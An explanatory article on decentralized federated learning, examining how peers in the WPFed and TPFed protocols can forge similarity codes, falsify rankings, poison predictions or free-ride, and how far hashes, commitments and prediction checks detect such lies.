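# How decentralized federated learning detects peers that lie about similarity and performance

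## Federated learning without a server, and what its peers can lie about

In federated learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server usually coordinates the training. In decentralized federated learning, the participants, called peers, exchange models or predictions directly, and no central party combines the results. Each peer must therefore decide which others to learn from. It often has to rely on what other peers report about their own models and about each other, and peers can lie when they benefit from it.

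### Training with a server

McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Text typed on phones is good training data for a model that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, so they wanted to train on the text without collecting it.

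A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the examples. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round of federated training into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available participants.
2. They download the current model.
3. Each trains the model on its own data, which produces a model update, the change in the parameters.
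4. The server collects and combines the updates.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The simplest way to combine the participants' models is a weighted average. If participant k has n_k examples out of n in total and ends the round with parameters w_k, the new shared model is the sum of (n_k / n) · w_k over all participants. Three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records would get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The records never leave the hospitals, but updates can still leak information about them. McMahan and colleagues point out that for one simple type of text model, an update reveals exactly which words the user typed.

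Every participant also depends on the server to check who takes part and to send out the combined model. If an attacker takes over the server, the whole federation suffers, which is why Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, call it a single point of failure. There may also be no party that everyone trusts to run the server.

### Training without one

Without a server, the peers take over its tasks. In a typical design, each peer trains on its own data and then averages its parameters with a partner's. The peer's new model is (1 − α) times its own plus α times the partner's, where α is between 0 and 1. The peers no longer share a single model, though a suitable design can make their separate models converge on one. Avent and colleagues treated this approach as related to federated learning but separate from it, because their definition required a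 server. Later authors mostly call it decentralized federated learning.

Peers can find partners in two ways. Under gossip, each peer has a fixed set of neighbours, for instance the two next to it in a ring, and exchanges models with them or with one of them at random. Information then spreads step by step through the network. Peers don't have to judge their partners, but a peer may never exchange models with the one that would help it most. Under free choice, any peer may contact any other, so it needs some information to choose among hundreds of strangers. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes TPFed, a system that uses free choice and gives peers a public noticeboard on which to look for partners.

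### Why the choice of partner matters

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same distribution. If someone shuffled all the records in a federation and dealt them out at random, each peer would hold IID data, and a model that suited one peer would tend to suit the rest. Hospital records are non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from peer to peer. A heart unit and a general medical unit, for example, see different patients with different chances of survival, so their honestly trained models differ too. One shared model may then serve no peer particularly well, so each peer has reason to keep its own model and to learn from peers whose models are both good and suited to its patients.

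Seidi, Roy and Das (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers*, measured how much centres gain from training with partners. They divided one hospital's intensive-care records into 230 small simulated centres, by care unit and two-year admission window. Mortality ranged from about 3% in one type of unit to 15% in another. Each centre predicted hospital deaths from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. The score was the chance that a model rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. Centres that trained alone averaged 0.587. Those that chose partners by measured benefit reached 0.753, about the same as averaging all the centres' models through a server (0.755).

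A version with one partner per centre scored 0.748 with no filter on candidates, 0.742 with a filter that admitted only similar ones, and 0.694 with a filter that admitted only dissimilar ones. Some of the gap between the two filters arose because 41% of centres found no acceptable partner under the second and went without. Filtering for similarity therefore added nothing to measuring benefit directly, while limiting the pool to dissimilar centres did real harm. WPFed, the system that TPFed revises, selects partners by similarity and ranking, and it also scored 0.694 in this comparison. These results support choosing partners carefully, but they give weaker support to choosing them by similarity alone.

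A peer can test another by sending it reference data, examples whose correct answers the sender knows, and scoring the predictions it returns. *SAGE* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) found that small tests of this kind mislead. Across twelve experimental configurations, methods that always chose the top-scoring neighbour did worse than choosing a neighbour at random. When two candidates are nearly equal, their scores on a small test differ mostly by chance. The number of examples needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

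The work also grows with the number of pairs. In a network of 230 peers, having every peer test every other takes 230 × 229, or 52,670, tests per round. Peers can reduce this work by sharing results. Each peer posts a short summary of its own model, from which others can estimate similarity, and a ranking of the few partners it has tested. A newcomer can then shortlist peers it has never dealt with, but any false summaries or rankings will affect that shortlist too.

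### Four kinds of lie

Suppose, for example, that a hospital, H, wants partners for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Five available peers have each posted a similarity code, here eight binary digits, computed so that similar models tend to get similar codes. H counts the positions in which each code differs from its own, 10110010. This count is the Hamming distance between the two codes. Peer A is honest, and the other four each tell one lie.

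| Peer | What H sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Code 10110110, distance 1 | The same |
| B | Code 10110010, distance 0 | B's model gives 01101011, distance 5. B copied H's code |
| C | A ranking, best first: D, E, B, A | C's own tests came out A, B, E, D |
| D | Predictions that rate dying patients as low-risk | D's model rates them as high-risk. D reverses the answers before sending them |
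| E | An update, with a claim of 20,000 records and five passes of training | E has 2,000 records, trained on none of them and re-sent A's previous update |

B lies about its own model by posting a forged code that makes it look like H's ideal partner. The forgery takes no skill because the codes are public. Li and colleagues add that an attacker can post many such codes and use up a victim's bandwidth on worthless candidates.

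C lies about other peers. It puts A last, which is bad-mouthing, a false negative rating of an honest peer. It also puts D first, which is a false positive rating. When peers vote on whether to accept an update, they can tell the same kind of lie by casting a false vote. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes validators that reject a rival's sound updates to ruin its reputation and push it out of the group that decides.

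D lies by corrupting the material it sends. This may be predictions, as in this example, or parameters, in which case the attack is usually called model poisoning. Poisoning can be crude, such as adding random noise, or designed to stay within the range of honest updates. Reversing the sign of every parameter leaves the size of an update unchanged, so a check on size alone will miss it.

E lies about having done the work. This is free-riding, because E collects the others' improvements and contributes nothing. The false record count can also give E more influence. If peers weight updates by number of records, as in the average above, and the other four have 5,000 each, E's true count would give it about 9% of the total weight, while its claimed count gives it half. Abed and colleagues criticise an existing system, LBFL, for basing reputation partly on self-reported numbers of records and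 training passes, which other peers can hardly verify.

If H went by the codes and C's ranking, it would probably pick B and D and pass over A.

Papers classify peer misbehavior in different ways. Abed and colleagues list a corrupted model, a corrupted vote and an absent contribution. Lying about similarity matters only where peers use published codes to choose partners, but there it comes before the other lies because it determines whose contributions are considered at all.

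A false report may be accidental. E's software, for example, might have re-sent an old file by mistake. A Byzantine peer is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, by malice or by fault. Dishonest peers may also act together. If C and D arranged the ranking between them, that is collusion. If one hospital set up C, D and fifty other accounts and ran them all, that is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many peers. Sybil attacks are particularly damaging to any rule that decides by counting peers, because the attacker can create enough accounts to form a majority.

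Hospitals do not currently choose partners in this way. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated projects between organizations. All reported that their projects ran under legal contracts, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. A contract does not stop a peer from sending a false update, but it lets the injured party sue. The example therefore describes the conditions researchers design these systems for, and it applies best to open networks, where peers may be strangers with no contract.

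### The tools

Most of the defences draw on the same few pieces of cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. The same message always gives the same digest. It should be very hard to work back from a digest to a message, or to find two messages with the same digest, according to MIT's course notes *Recitation 6* (2023). Any change to the message will almost certainly change the digest, according to the US government's specification, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). Anyone who has kept a file's digest can therefore tell whether the file has changed.

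Similarity codes come from locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar outputs. One common method treats a model's parameters as a point in a space of many dimensions and draws random planes through the origin. Each digit of the code records which side of one plane the point is on. Two models that lie in nearly the same direction from the origin are on the same side of most planes, so their codes differ in few digits. The codes are much shorter than the models, but they only estimate similarity. Nothing in a code ties it to the model that a peer actually uses.

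A digital signature lets others check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so if C signs its ranking, C cannot easily claim later that somebody else wrote it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this non-repudiation.

A ledger here is a blockchain that serves as a public record, which all peers can read and none can rewrite alone. Each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and everyone can see the mismatch. TPFed's noticeboard is a ledger of this type.

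A commitment is a value that someone publishes to fix a message before revealing it. Stanford University's *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (2023) compares it to a locked opaque box. The commitment is hiding if nobody can tell from the outside what the box contains, and binding if the box's owner cannot swap the contents before opening it. The usual way to make a commitment is to hash the message together with a secret random string called a salt.

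The salt is important when there are few possible messages. C can rank four partners in only 24 ways, so if it published a hash of its ranking without a salt, anyone could hash all 24 and see which one matched. With a salt, the attacker also has to guess the salt. The Stanford notes treat the hash function as perfectly random and show that q guesses find a λ-bit salt with probability at most q / (2^λ − q). For a 128-bit salt and a trillion guesses, that is less than one in 10^26.

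Commitments make it possible for people who do not trust one another to speak, in effect, at the same time. In a commit-reveal procedure for rankings:

1. Each peer writes its ranking, draws a salt, and posts the hash of the two together.
2. Once all the commitments are on the ledger, or a deadline has passed, each peer posts its ranking and its salt.
3. Anyone can hash what a peer has revealed and compare the result with that peer's commitment. If they differ, the ranking does not count.

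Peers cannot copy each other's rankings in the first step because they cannot read them, and they cannot change their own in the second. A peer can still refuse to reveal its ranking if it dislikes where the results are heading, so the procedure needs a rule for refusals, such as a penalty.

### Unchanged is not the same as true

Suppose C uses every one of these tools. It writes its false ranking, adds a salt, posts the commitment, and reveals on time with a valid signature. The hashes match and the ledger is intact, so every check succeeds even though the ranking is false.

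A commitment proves that its author has not changed a statement, but not that the statement was true. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the commit-reveal step in TPFed "cannot verify the honesty of the ranking source itself". Signatures and ledgers have the same limit, because they preserve false entries as well as correct ones.

Holding a peer to its statements is still useful. C cannot wait to see how others rank A and then match them, and if evidence against its ranking turns up later, C cannot deny having given it. Comparing hashes directly detects a lie in one case, when E re-sends A's update exactly and the two digests are identical. E can avoid this by changing a single parameter slightly.

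Checking the rest requires information from outside the statement itself, which is easier to get for some lies than for others. H holds the correct answers to its reference data, so it can see that D's predictions are wrong. B's forged code is also among the easier lies to test, because H can run the same examples through B's model and its own and see whether the answers are as close as the codes suggest. H cannot check C's ranking against its own data, because the ranking rests on exchanges between C and other peers that H never saw. To verify that E trained on 20,000 records, someone might have to repeat the training. H could also stop trying to identify liars and combine updates by a rule such as the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far.

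## TPFed: checking claimed model similarity against a peer's predictions

In the hospital example, peer B copied H's similarity code to look like an ideal partner. WPFed (October 2024) and its revision TPFed (December 2025) are meant to catch this kind of forgery. In both, H sends a peer some examples and checks the predictions it returns. The two versions choose partners and learn from them in much the same way. In WPFed, however, H ignores the half of its neighbours whose predictions differ most from its own. In TPFed, H compares each neighbour's predictions with the distance implied by that neighbour's code, and blacklists any neighbour whose predictions don't fit.

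### One round

In each round, H goes through these steps:

1. H reads the other peers' latest similarity codes and rankings from the ledger.
2. For each peer, H finds the Hamming distance d between the two codes. It also computes the peer's ranking score s, which is higher the better other peers have ranked it.
3. H gives each peer the weight w = s · exp(−γd) and takes the N peers with the highest weights as its neighbours. The constant γ sets how much distance counts.
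4. H sends reference data to its neighbours, and they return their models' predictions.
5. H scores the predictions against the correct answers and runs the similarity check.
6. H trains its model on its own records and on the predictions of the neighbours that passed.
7. H posts the code of its updated model, with a commitment to its new ranking.

The training in step 6 is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others. H never receives a neighbour's parameters. In WPFed, it looks for the parameters m that minimize

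α · (error on H's own records) + (1 − α) · ‖f(m, X) − p‖²

where f(m, X) stands for the model's predictions on the reference data X, and p is the average of the neighbours' predictions. Suppose three neighbours put a patient's risk of death at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Their average is 0.53, and training pulls H's model towards it. If H throws out the third answer, the average rises to 0.75. The average is unweighted, so w determines which peers become neighbours but has no effect on their influence afterwards. A forger that only just gets in counts as much as the best neighbour.

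The WPFed experiments used images of handwritten digits, heart recordings from 35 people with and without sleep apnoea, and brain recordings of 40 sleepers. The best results came with α = 0.6 and γ = 1 on all three datasets, and with 12 neighbours for the digits, 10 for the heart recordings and 8 for the brain recordings. But the digit experiment had only 10 peers, so no peer could have had more than nine neighbours. If the reported settings are right, every peer in that experiment learned from every other, and the codes played no part in selection.

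Li and colleagues call their protocol "all-in-one" because H uses the same predictions to train its own model, measure the neighbour's quality and check the neighbour's code. This is a strength of the design because a neighbour cannot give H good predictions for testing and bad ones for training.

The protocol needs reference data that H can show to strangers. For the two medical datasets, the WPFed experiments put 20% of the data from all patients into a shared pool. Real hospitals could rarely do that and would need a suitable public dataset instead. Xiao and colleagues, whose system also tests peers by their predictions, note that this kind of test keeps labels and parameters private but reveals the examples and the peers' answers.

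### What a similarity code measures

Li and colleagues leave the choice of hash function open. Random-hyperplane hashing, described in the previous section, is one example of how such a code can work. Charikar (2002) set out its mathematics in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*.

To produce one digit, the peers agree on a list of random numbers as long as the list of model parameters. Each peer multiplies every parameter by the random number in the same position and adds up the products. The digit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each random list defines one of the planes, and two models get different digits only if that plane passes between them. If the angle between the models is θ, this happens with probability θ/π, the angle as a share of 180 degrees. The share of digits that differ is therefore an estimate of θ/π.

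Peer A's code differs from H's in one digit of eight, which suggests an angle of 22.5 degrees. B's true code differs in five, which suggests 112.5 degrees. With only eight digits, these estimates are very rough. If the true angle between A and H is 22.5 degrees, the standard error is about 21 degrees, but it falls below 4 degrees with 256 digits.

Two models can predict differently even when the angle between their parameter lists is small, and similarly even when it is large. Most neural networks contain hidden units, which compute intermediate values between the input and the output. Reordering these units reorders the parameters but leaves every prediction the same. For example, a tiny model might have two hidden units. The first multiplies the input by 3 and the second by −1. Each passes on its result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the model outputs twice the first value plus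 the second. Its parameters are (3, −1, 2, 1). Swapping the units changes them to (−1, 3, 1, 2) without changing any output. The angle between the two lists is about 98 degrees, so their codes would be expected to differ in 54% of digits, compared with about half for two unrelated lists.

*Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of possible orders as the product of the factorials of the layers' widths. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, that is more than 10^1013. Two peers that start from different random parameters will probably settle on different orders, even if they learn the same thing.

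The codes are therefore useful only if all peers use the same network design and start from the same initial parameters. In ordinary federated learning, the server sends these out. *DecHW* (2026) points out that without a server, no party can enforce a common start, and peers' models then differ in their initialization and in how far they have been trained. The peers could post a common starting model on the ledger, but that would not help a hospital that already has a model of a different design. The WPFed paper lists this among its limitations.

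When peers share a starting point, there is some evidence that comparing parameters is a good way to choose partners. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) compared two versions of a method called DAC, one that chose neighbours by the angle between parameters and one that chose them by how well their models did on local data. The version using local data did worse in all 97 configurations, by 4.2 percentage points on average and by up to 39 where data were very sparse. The paper attributes this to noisy tests on small samples, the same problem that Xiao and colleagues found. However, the two versions also sampled and averaged their neighbours differently, so the gap is not all due to the measure of similarity. In WPFed, selecting neighbours without the codes lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

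### Why forging pays

Small distances greatly increase a peer's weight, because with γ = 1 each additional differing digit divides the weight by about 2.7. Suppose A has the top ranking score of 1, B has a poor score of 0.2, and another honest peer, F, has a top score and a rather different model.

| Peer | Ranking score s | Distance d | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| F, honest | 1 | 5 | 0.0067 |
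| B, posting its own code | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0013 |
| B, posting H's code | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

B raises its weight almost 150-fold by copying H's code. Its weight is then about thirty times F's, even though other peers rank F far higher. A ranking score five times as good offsets only 1.6 digits of distance.

Longer codes make the similarity estimate more accurate, but they also make forging even more advantageous unless γ is reduced to match. At an angle of 22.5 degrees, two honest peers with 256-digit codes would differ in about 32 digits. With γ = 1, the honest peer's weight would then be around 10^−14, and a forger with almost any ranking score above zero would receive a higher weight. A smaller γ reduces the advantage of copying by giving the rankings more influence, but peers can falsify those too.

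### WPFed: dropping the half that disagrees

In WPFed, H compares its neighbours' predictions on the reference data with its own, keeps the half of the neighbours whose predictions are closest, and ignores the rest. The reasoning is that a neighbour with a truly similar model should give similar answers, so a forger with a different model should end up in the ignored half.

This rule needs no threshold, but H drops half of its neighbours in every round, even if all ten are honest. The five it drops will tend to be peers it might have learned from, because their patients differ from H's or because their models are better and so disagree with H's when it is wrong.

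The rule also fails when most neighbours are forgers. If six of the ten neighbours forge their codes, only four are honest. H still keeps five, so it includes at least one forger even if the comparison sorts the peers perfectly, and that forger supplies a fifth of the average. With eight forgers, at least three of the five are forgers.

Forgers can be a majority of a peer's neighbours without being a majority of the network, because forging helps them get chosen. In a network the size of the one in the heart experiment, a peer chooses ten neighbours from 34 others. If 17 of those others copy the peer's code and have reasonable ranking scores, they can fill all ten places. The filter then keeps five of the ten, and all five are forgers.

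### TPFed: comparing the claim with the answers

TPFed tests each neighbour separately instead of rejecting a fixed half. H compares the distance implied by the neighbour's code with the divergence it measures from the neighbour's predictions. If the mismatch exceeds a tolerance, H treats the code as forged and blacklists the neighbour. In principle, this removes both faults of the earlier rule, because H can keep all ten neighbours when everyone is honest and reject all six when six forge their codes.

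Whether the check works depends on what H measures. The divergence equation compares the neighbour's output with the true labels of the reference data and does not use H's own predictions. It therefore measures the neighbour's accuracy, not its similarity to H.

Suppose H's reference data contain four patients, and H's model makes a bad mistake on the third. Peer G has exactly the same model as H, while peer J has a different and better one.

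| Patient | Outcome | H's predicted risk of death | G's | J's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Survived | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Died | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Survived | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A common measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. By this measure G's error is 0.48 and J's is 0.11. If G posts its true code, at distance 0 from H's, its error looks too large for such a close match. J's error fits that claim much better if J forges a code at distance 0. The check could therefore blacklist the honest peer and pass the forger. Comparing each peer's predictions with H's own would avoid this mistake, since G's are identical to H's and J's differ by 0.7 on the third patient.

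The confusion goes back to WPFed. Its step-by-step listing also bases the similarity check on the error against the labels, but when WPFed discusses its forgery experiment, it says the check works because attackers cannot see the target's own predictions. That explanation makes sense only if H compares its own predictions with the neighbour's.

Checking accuracy still helps H catch forgers whose predictions are bad, and these are the most likely to do damage. But it doesn't verify the claimed similarity, and it can lead H to mistake a weak peer for a dishonest one. H might make this mistake with a small hospital that has just joined and has similar patients but a half-trained model.

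The distance is a number of digits and the divergence is an error on predictions, so H also needs a rule for how much divergence to expect at a given distance, and a tolerance around it. The mathematics of the codes provides neither, because the formula θ/π relates digits to the angle between parameters, and the example with swapped units shows that two models can be at a wide angle and still make identical predictions. Whoever runs the system has to work out the rule and the tolerance for its models and data, for instance by measuring pairs of peers known to be honest, though such pairs may be hard to find in an open network.

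The tolerance matters more in TPFed than a threshold would in WPFed, because a blacklisted peer stays excluded, while a peer that WPFed's filter drops unfairly can return in the next round. If an honest peer has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance in any one round, and the rounds are independent, it has a 63% chance of being on H's blacklist after 100 rounds. H can reduce this risk by widening the tolerance, using more reference examples, or waiting for several failures before it acts. However, a wider tolerance makes it easier for forgeries to pass, and waiting gives forgers more rounds before H blacklists them.

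### The experiments

In the forgery experiment, the peers train honestly until the attack begins in round 50. In the 2024 text, the attackers control half of the target's potential neighbours. They change their codes to closely match the target's, and once the target chooses them, they send it malicious predictions. The target's accuracy fell substantially without the similarity check but stayed about the same with it.

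This supports the check against attackers who forge a code but don't try to forge matching predictions, and is less informative about more careful attackers. The 2024 text reports that half of the potential neighbours were attackers, but not how many attackers the target chose, and the filter's success depends on that number. If attackers made up more than half of the chosen neighbours, some must have passed the filter, and the target's steady accuracy would need another explanation. The attackers also targeted only one peer, so the experiment cannot show how often the check harms honest peers elsewhere in the network.

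Li and colleagues also tested TPFed with corrupted reference data, a weak point for any system that judges peers by their predictions. If someone flips the labels of 20% of the examples in a yes-or-no task, a peer whose predictions are all correct will appear to be right only 80% of the time, and a check against labels may reject it. Comparing the peer's predictions with H's own would not use those labels. Corrupted inputs are harder to avoid, because H also learns from its neighbours' predictions on them. If the heart recordings are mostly noise, even honest neighbours' predictions can be of little use to H. If the reference data comes from a common pool, a fault in it can mislead every peer that uses the pool, not just H.

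### Does passing the check make an attacker useful?

TPFed makes it harder for a forger to prepare its answers by randomizing the queries, so that a peer doesn't know in advance which examples it will receive. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who still answers well is in effect a useful teacher, because it needs a good model to pass, and H benefits from learning from a good model whatever its owner's motives.

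H learns only from predictions, which limits the harm any one neighbour can do. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) compares this approach, distillation, with averaging parameters. A single dishonest participant can move an average of parameters to any value. If two honest participants send 2 and 4, and the attacker wants an average of 100, it sends 294. Predicted probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so one neighbour in ten can shift an average prediction by at most 0.1. In the paper's tests, accuracy collapsed under parameter averaging when 10% of participants sent random noise, while distillation lost only a few points when 45% of participants gave random labels.

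But an attacker can pass this check without teaching H anything. If the reference data and their labels are public, B can store the correct labels, which H already has, and look them up in whatever order H asks. If H instead tests for agreement with its own predictions, B can get those predictions from H, because peers in this protocol answer one another's queries. B chooses H as a neighbour, sends it examples from the public pool, and later returns H's own answers. B then agrees with H almost perfectly, and H trains towards the predictions it already makes. If five of ten neighbours do this, half of the average that H learns from consists of its own predictions. This doesn't harm H directly, but B takes the place of an honest peer and still collects whatever H offers in return.

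An attacker can also do damage with answers that look normal. Roux and colleagues designed an attack in which dishonest participants look at all the honest predictions for an example and send a copy of the one that will mislead the model most. Each false answer is one that an honest participant gave for that example, so a filter for unusual answers has little to detect. They tested the attack with 20 participants, nine of them dishonest, on sorting images into 100 classes. Accuracy was 66.8% when everyone was honest. With the researchers' own defence in place, it was 57.2% under the more harmful of two undisguised attacks and 46.4% under the disguised one.

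These numbers do not apply directly to TPFed, because Roux and colleagues used a central server, IID data and unlabelled reference data. H has labels, so it could notice a neighbour that repeatedly chose the worst available answer. The attackers would also need the honest peers' answers before replying to H, though they could get them by sending those peers the same queries. Non-IID data would probably help the attackers, because honest predictions would vary more and give them a wider choice of misleading answers. Passing a check with a tolerance shows at most that an attacker's answers were close enough, and an attacker can still use answers within the tolerance to push H's model in a direction of its choice.

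It is also unclear what H learns from perfectly accurate answers. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up abilities or habits unrelated to those outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied this in a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three that had no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits with the first ten outputs. They then trained a student with the same initial parameters to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognized digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a picture of a digit.

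They then repeated the training, removing from each step the part that also improved digit recognition. Accuracy dropped to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's three outputs as well as before. How closely the student matched the outputs it trained on therefore did not indicate what else it had learned.

Subliminal learning is relevant to TPFed because both it and the similarity codes need models that start from the same or nearly the same parameters. But in TPFed, H learns from an average of several neighbours and from its own records, and after many rounds the models have moved away from their common start. In the experiment, the teacher also passed on a useful skill, and it remains to be shown that an attacker could pass on something harmful in this way under TPFed's conditions. However, the experiment contradicts an assumption in the argument about useful teachers, that correct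 answers on reference data firmly limit what a student takes from its teacher.

### Coming back under a new name

A blacklist works only if the attacker cannot open another account. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pretend to be many, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic. TPFed has no such authority. Li and colleagues rely on the ledger's fees to discourage new identities, since each identity must pay to post its announcements.

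At current prices, this is a weak deterrent. TPFed assumes a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and records the results on a public blockchain such as Ethereum. According to the Ethereum project's page on *layer 2*, the average transaction costs $0.067 on Ethereum itself and $0.0015 on layer-2 networks. At the layer-2 price, one transaction for each of a thousand new identities would cost $1.50 in total. An announcement in TPFed may cost more than the average transaction, but even at ten times the price the total would be $15.

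Fees also change for reasons unrelated to attackers, so a deterrent that relies on fees gets weaker whenever engineers add capacity. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) reports that a basic transfer on Ethereum itself cost less than a cent in early May 2026, after a series of upgrades made the network cheaper to use. According to research reviewed in *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026), an upgrade in 2024 lowered fees on rollups, a common type of layer-2 network, and congestion had little effect on Ethereum's fees until blocks were 90% full.

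The system could deliberately charge more, but honest peers would pay more too. At $1 per announcement, an attacker would pay $1,000 for a thousand new identities, and each honest peer would pay $100 over 100 rounds. A one-time joining fee would fall more heavily on attackers who keep rejoining, but it would also discourage small hospitals from trying the system.

The ranking score is probably a bigger obstacle for a new account. A peer's weight w is its score s multiplied by a function of distance, so a peer with a score of zero has a weight of zero, however well it forges its code. It needs other peers to rank it highly before it can be chosen, but an attacker with a thousand accounts could have them rank one another.

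## TPFed: committing to peer rankings before they are revealed

A peer can forge its similarity code alone, but it needs accomplices or extra accounts to raise its ranking score, which depends on what other peers report. TPFed makes peers commit to their rankings before revealing them, so they can't change a ranking after reading everyone else's. This doesn't stop a group from agreeing on false rankings beforehand. Li and colleagues rely on each peer's own tests to counter that.

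### From test results to a score

When H has its neighbours' predictions on the reference data, it computes each neighbour's loss, the error against the correct answers. It then sorts the neighbours from the lowest loss to the highest, and this list is H's ranking. Every peer posts one, and anyone can work out a peer's score from them:

s = (rankings that place the peer in their top K) / (rankings that contain the peer)

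Suppose K = 2 and four peers, F, G, J and C, have posted rankings. F's list is A, G, E, D, G's is A, F, B, and J's is F, A, D. C's own tests gave the ranking A, B, E, D, but C posts the reverse, D, E, B, A.

| Peer | Rankings containing it | Score if C is honest | Score if C lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

C's lie lowers A's score by a quarter, but it helps D much more, because D had no chance of becoming H's neighbour with a score of zero. If D also copies H's code, its weight rises from 0 to 0.33. A's code differs from H's in one digit, and its weight is now 0.28, so D ranks above A.

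Honest rankings can mislead too, because a peer's place in the top K depends on which other peers are ranked with it. The third-best peer in the network scores zero if everyone who tests it also tests the two best, while a mediocre peer scores 1 if its testers have otherwise tested only worse ones. Rankings also depend on the reference data. In the TPFed experiments, each peer draws its sample from a common public pool, and the peers that do well on that pool may not do well on H's patients.

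### What a few accomplices can do

Suppose m honest rankings contain D, and h of them put it in the top K. If c accomplices also put D in their top K, its score rises from h/m to (h + c)/(m + c). The effect is largest when few other peers have tested D. The table shows how three accomplices change D's score when no honest peer has put it in the top K.

| Honest rankings containing D | Score without accomplices | Score with three |
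|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.09 |

A new account needs only one accomplice to get a perfect score, since its single ranking would be favourable. An honest newcomer has no score until another peer tests it. The system could reduce the dishonest account's advantage by adding, say, five imaginary unfavourable rankings to every peer's total. One favourable ranking would then give a score of only 1/6, but honest newcomers would also start with lower scores.

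Bad-mouthing achieves less. If A is in the top K of four honest rankings and three colluders put it lower, its score falls from 1 to 0.57. With γ = 1, it takes seven such rankings to reduce A's weight as much as one more differing digit in its code would. A group can also praise and bad-mouth at once by putting its own members in the first K places of each list and honest rivals below them.

### Committing first

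In TPFed's version of commit-reveal, H posts a digest of its peer ranking along with its new similarity code, then posts the ranking itself once the other peers' digests are on the ledger. This is meant to stop C from copying another peer's ranking instead of running the tests itself, or from seeing which peers are nearly tied and adjusting its own ranking to decide which comes out ahead.

A peer that has already decided to lie gains less from reading the other rankings first. Whatever the other peers wrote, putting a friend in the top K can only help the friend's score, and putting a rival below it can only hurt the rival's. Each list has limited places, so seeing the other rankings would help colluders work out where a place counts most. But they can probably learn nearly as much from the previous round's rankings, which are already public.

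### Guessing a hidden ranking

TPFed's published formula hashes the ranking without a salt. The digest still binds H to its list. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) explains that binding depends on how hard it is to find two messages with the same digest. A salt doesn't affect that difficulty. But the digest hides the list badly, because anyone who knows H's neighbours can hash every possible order and look for a match.

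Eight neighbours can be ranked in 40,320 possible orders, and ten in 3,628,800. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so it can try every order in 0.04 seconds for eight neighbours and in under four seconds for ten.

The attacker can usually work out who H's neighbours are before H has tested anyone. H chooses them by applying a fixed calculation to codes and scores on the ledger, so anyone who knows γ and the number of neighbours H chooses can repeat it. H's blacklist is private and may change the result a little, but an attacker can allow for that by trying a few more candidates.

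If H chose some neighbours at random, outsiders could no longer compute the whole list. In a network of 100 peers, with six of H's eight neighbours known and two random, there are about 172 million possible rankings, which the laptop can try in just under three minutes. If all eight are unknown, the number rises to 6.9 × 10^15, which would take about 80 days at a billion hashes a second, or two hours on a thousand machines of that speed. Random choice therefore slows the attack but is a poor substitute for a salt.

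Choosing some neighbours at random also has a drawback, because other peers can't check whether those neighbours are the ones a ranking's author should have tested. When neighbours follow from public data, other peers can check this and reject a ranking that lists only the author's friends. Colluders could get around that check anyway by posting nearly identical codes, which would make them one another's natural neighbours.

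A salt prevents the guessing even if everyone knows the neighbours. H needs a new salt in every round because it publishes the old one with the ranking, and anyone who knows the salt can find the ranking in at most 40,320 guesses. Salted hashes are already standard practice elsewhere. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out an internet standard for revealing chosen facts from a digital document, and the OpenWallet Foundation's guide to this method, *selective disclosure mechanics*, uses random 128-bit salts.

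### Copied and withheld rankings

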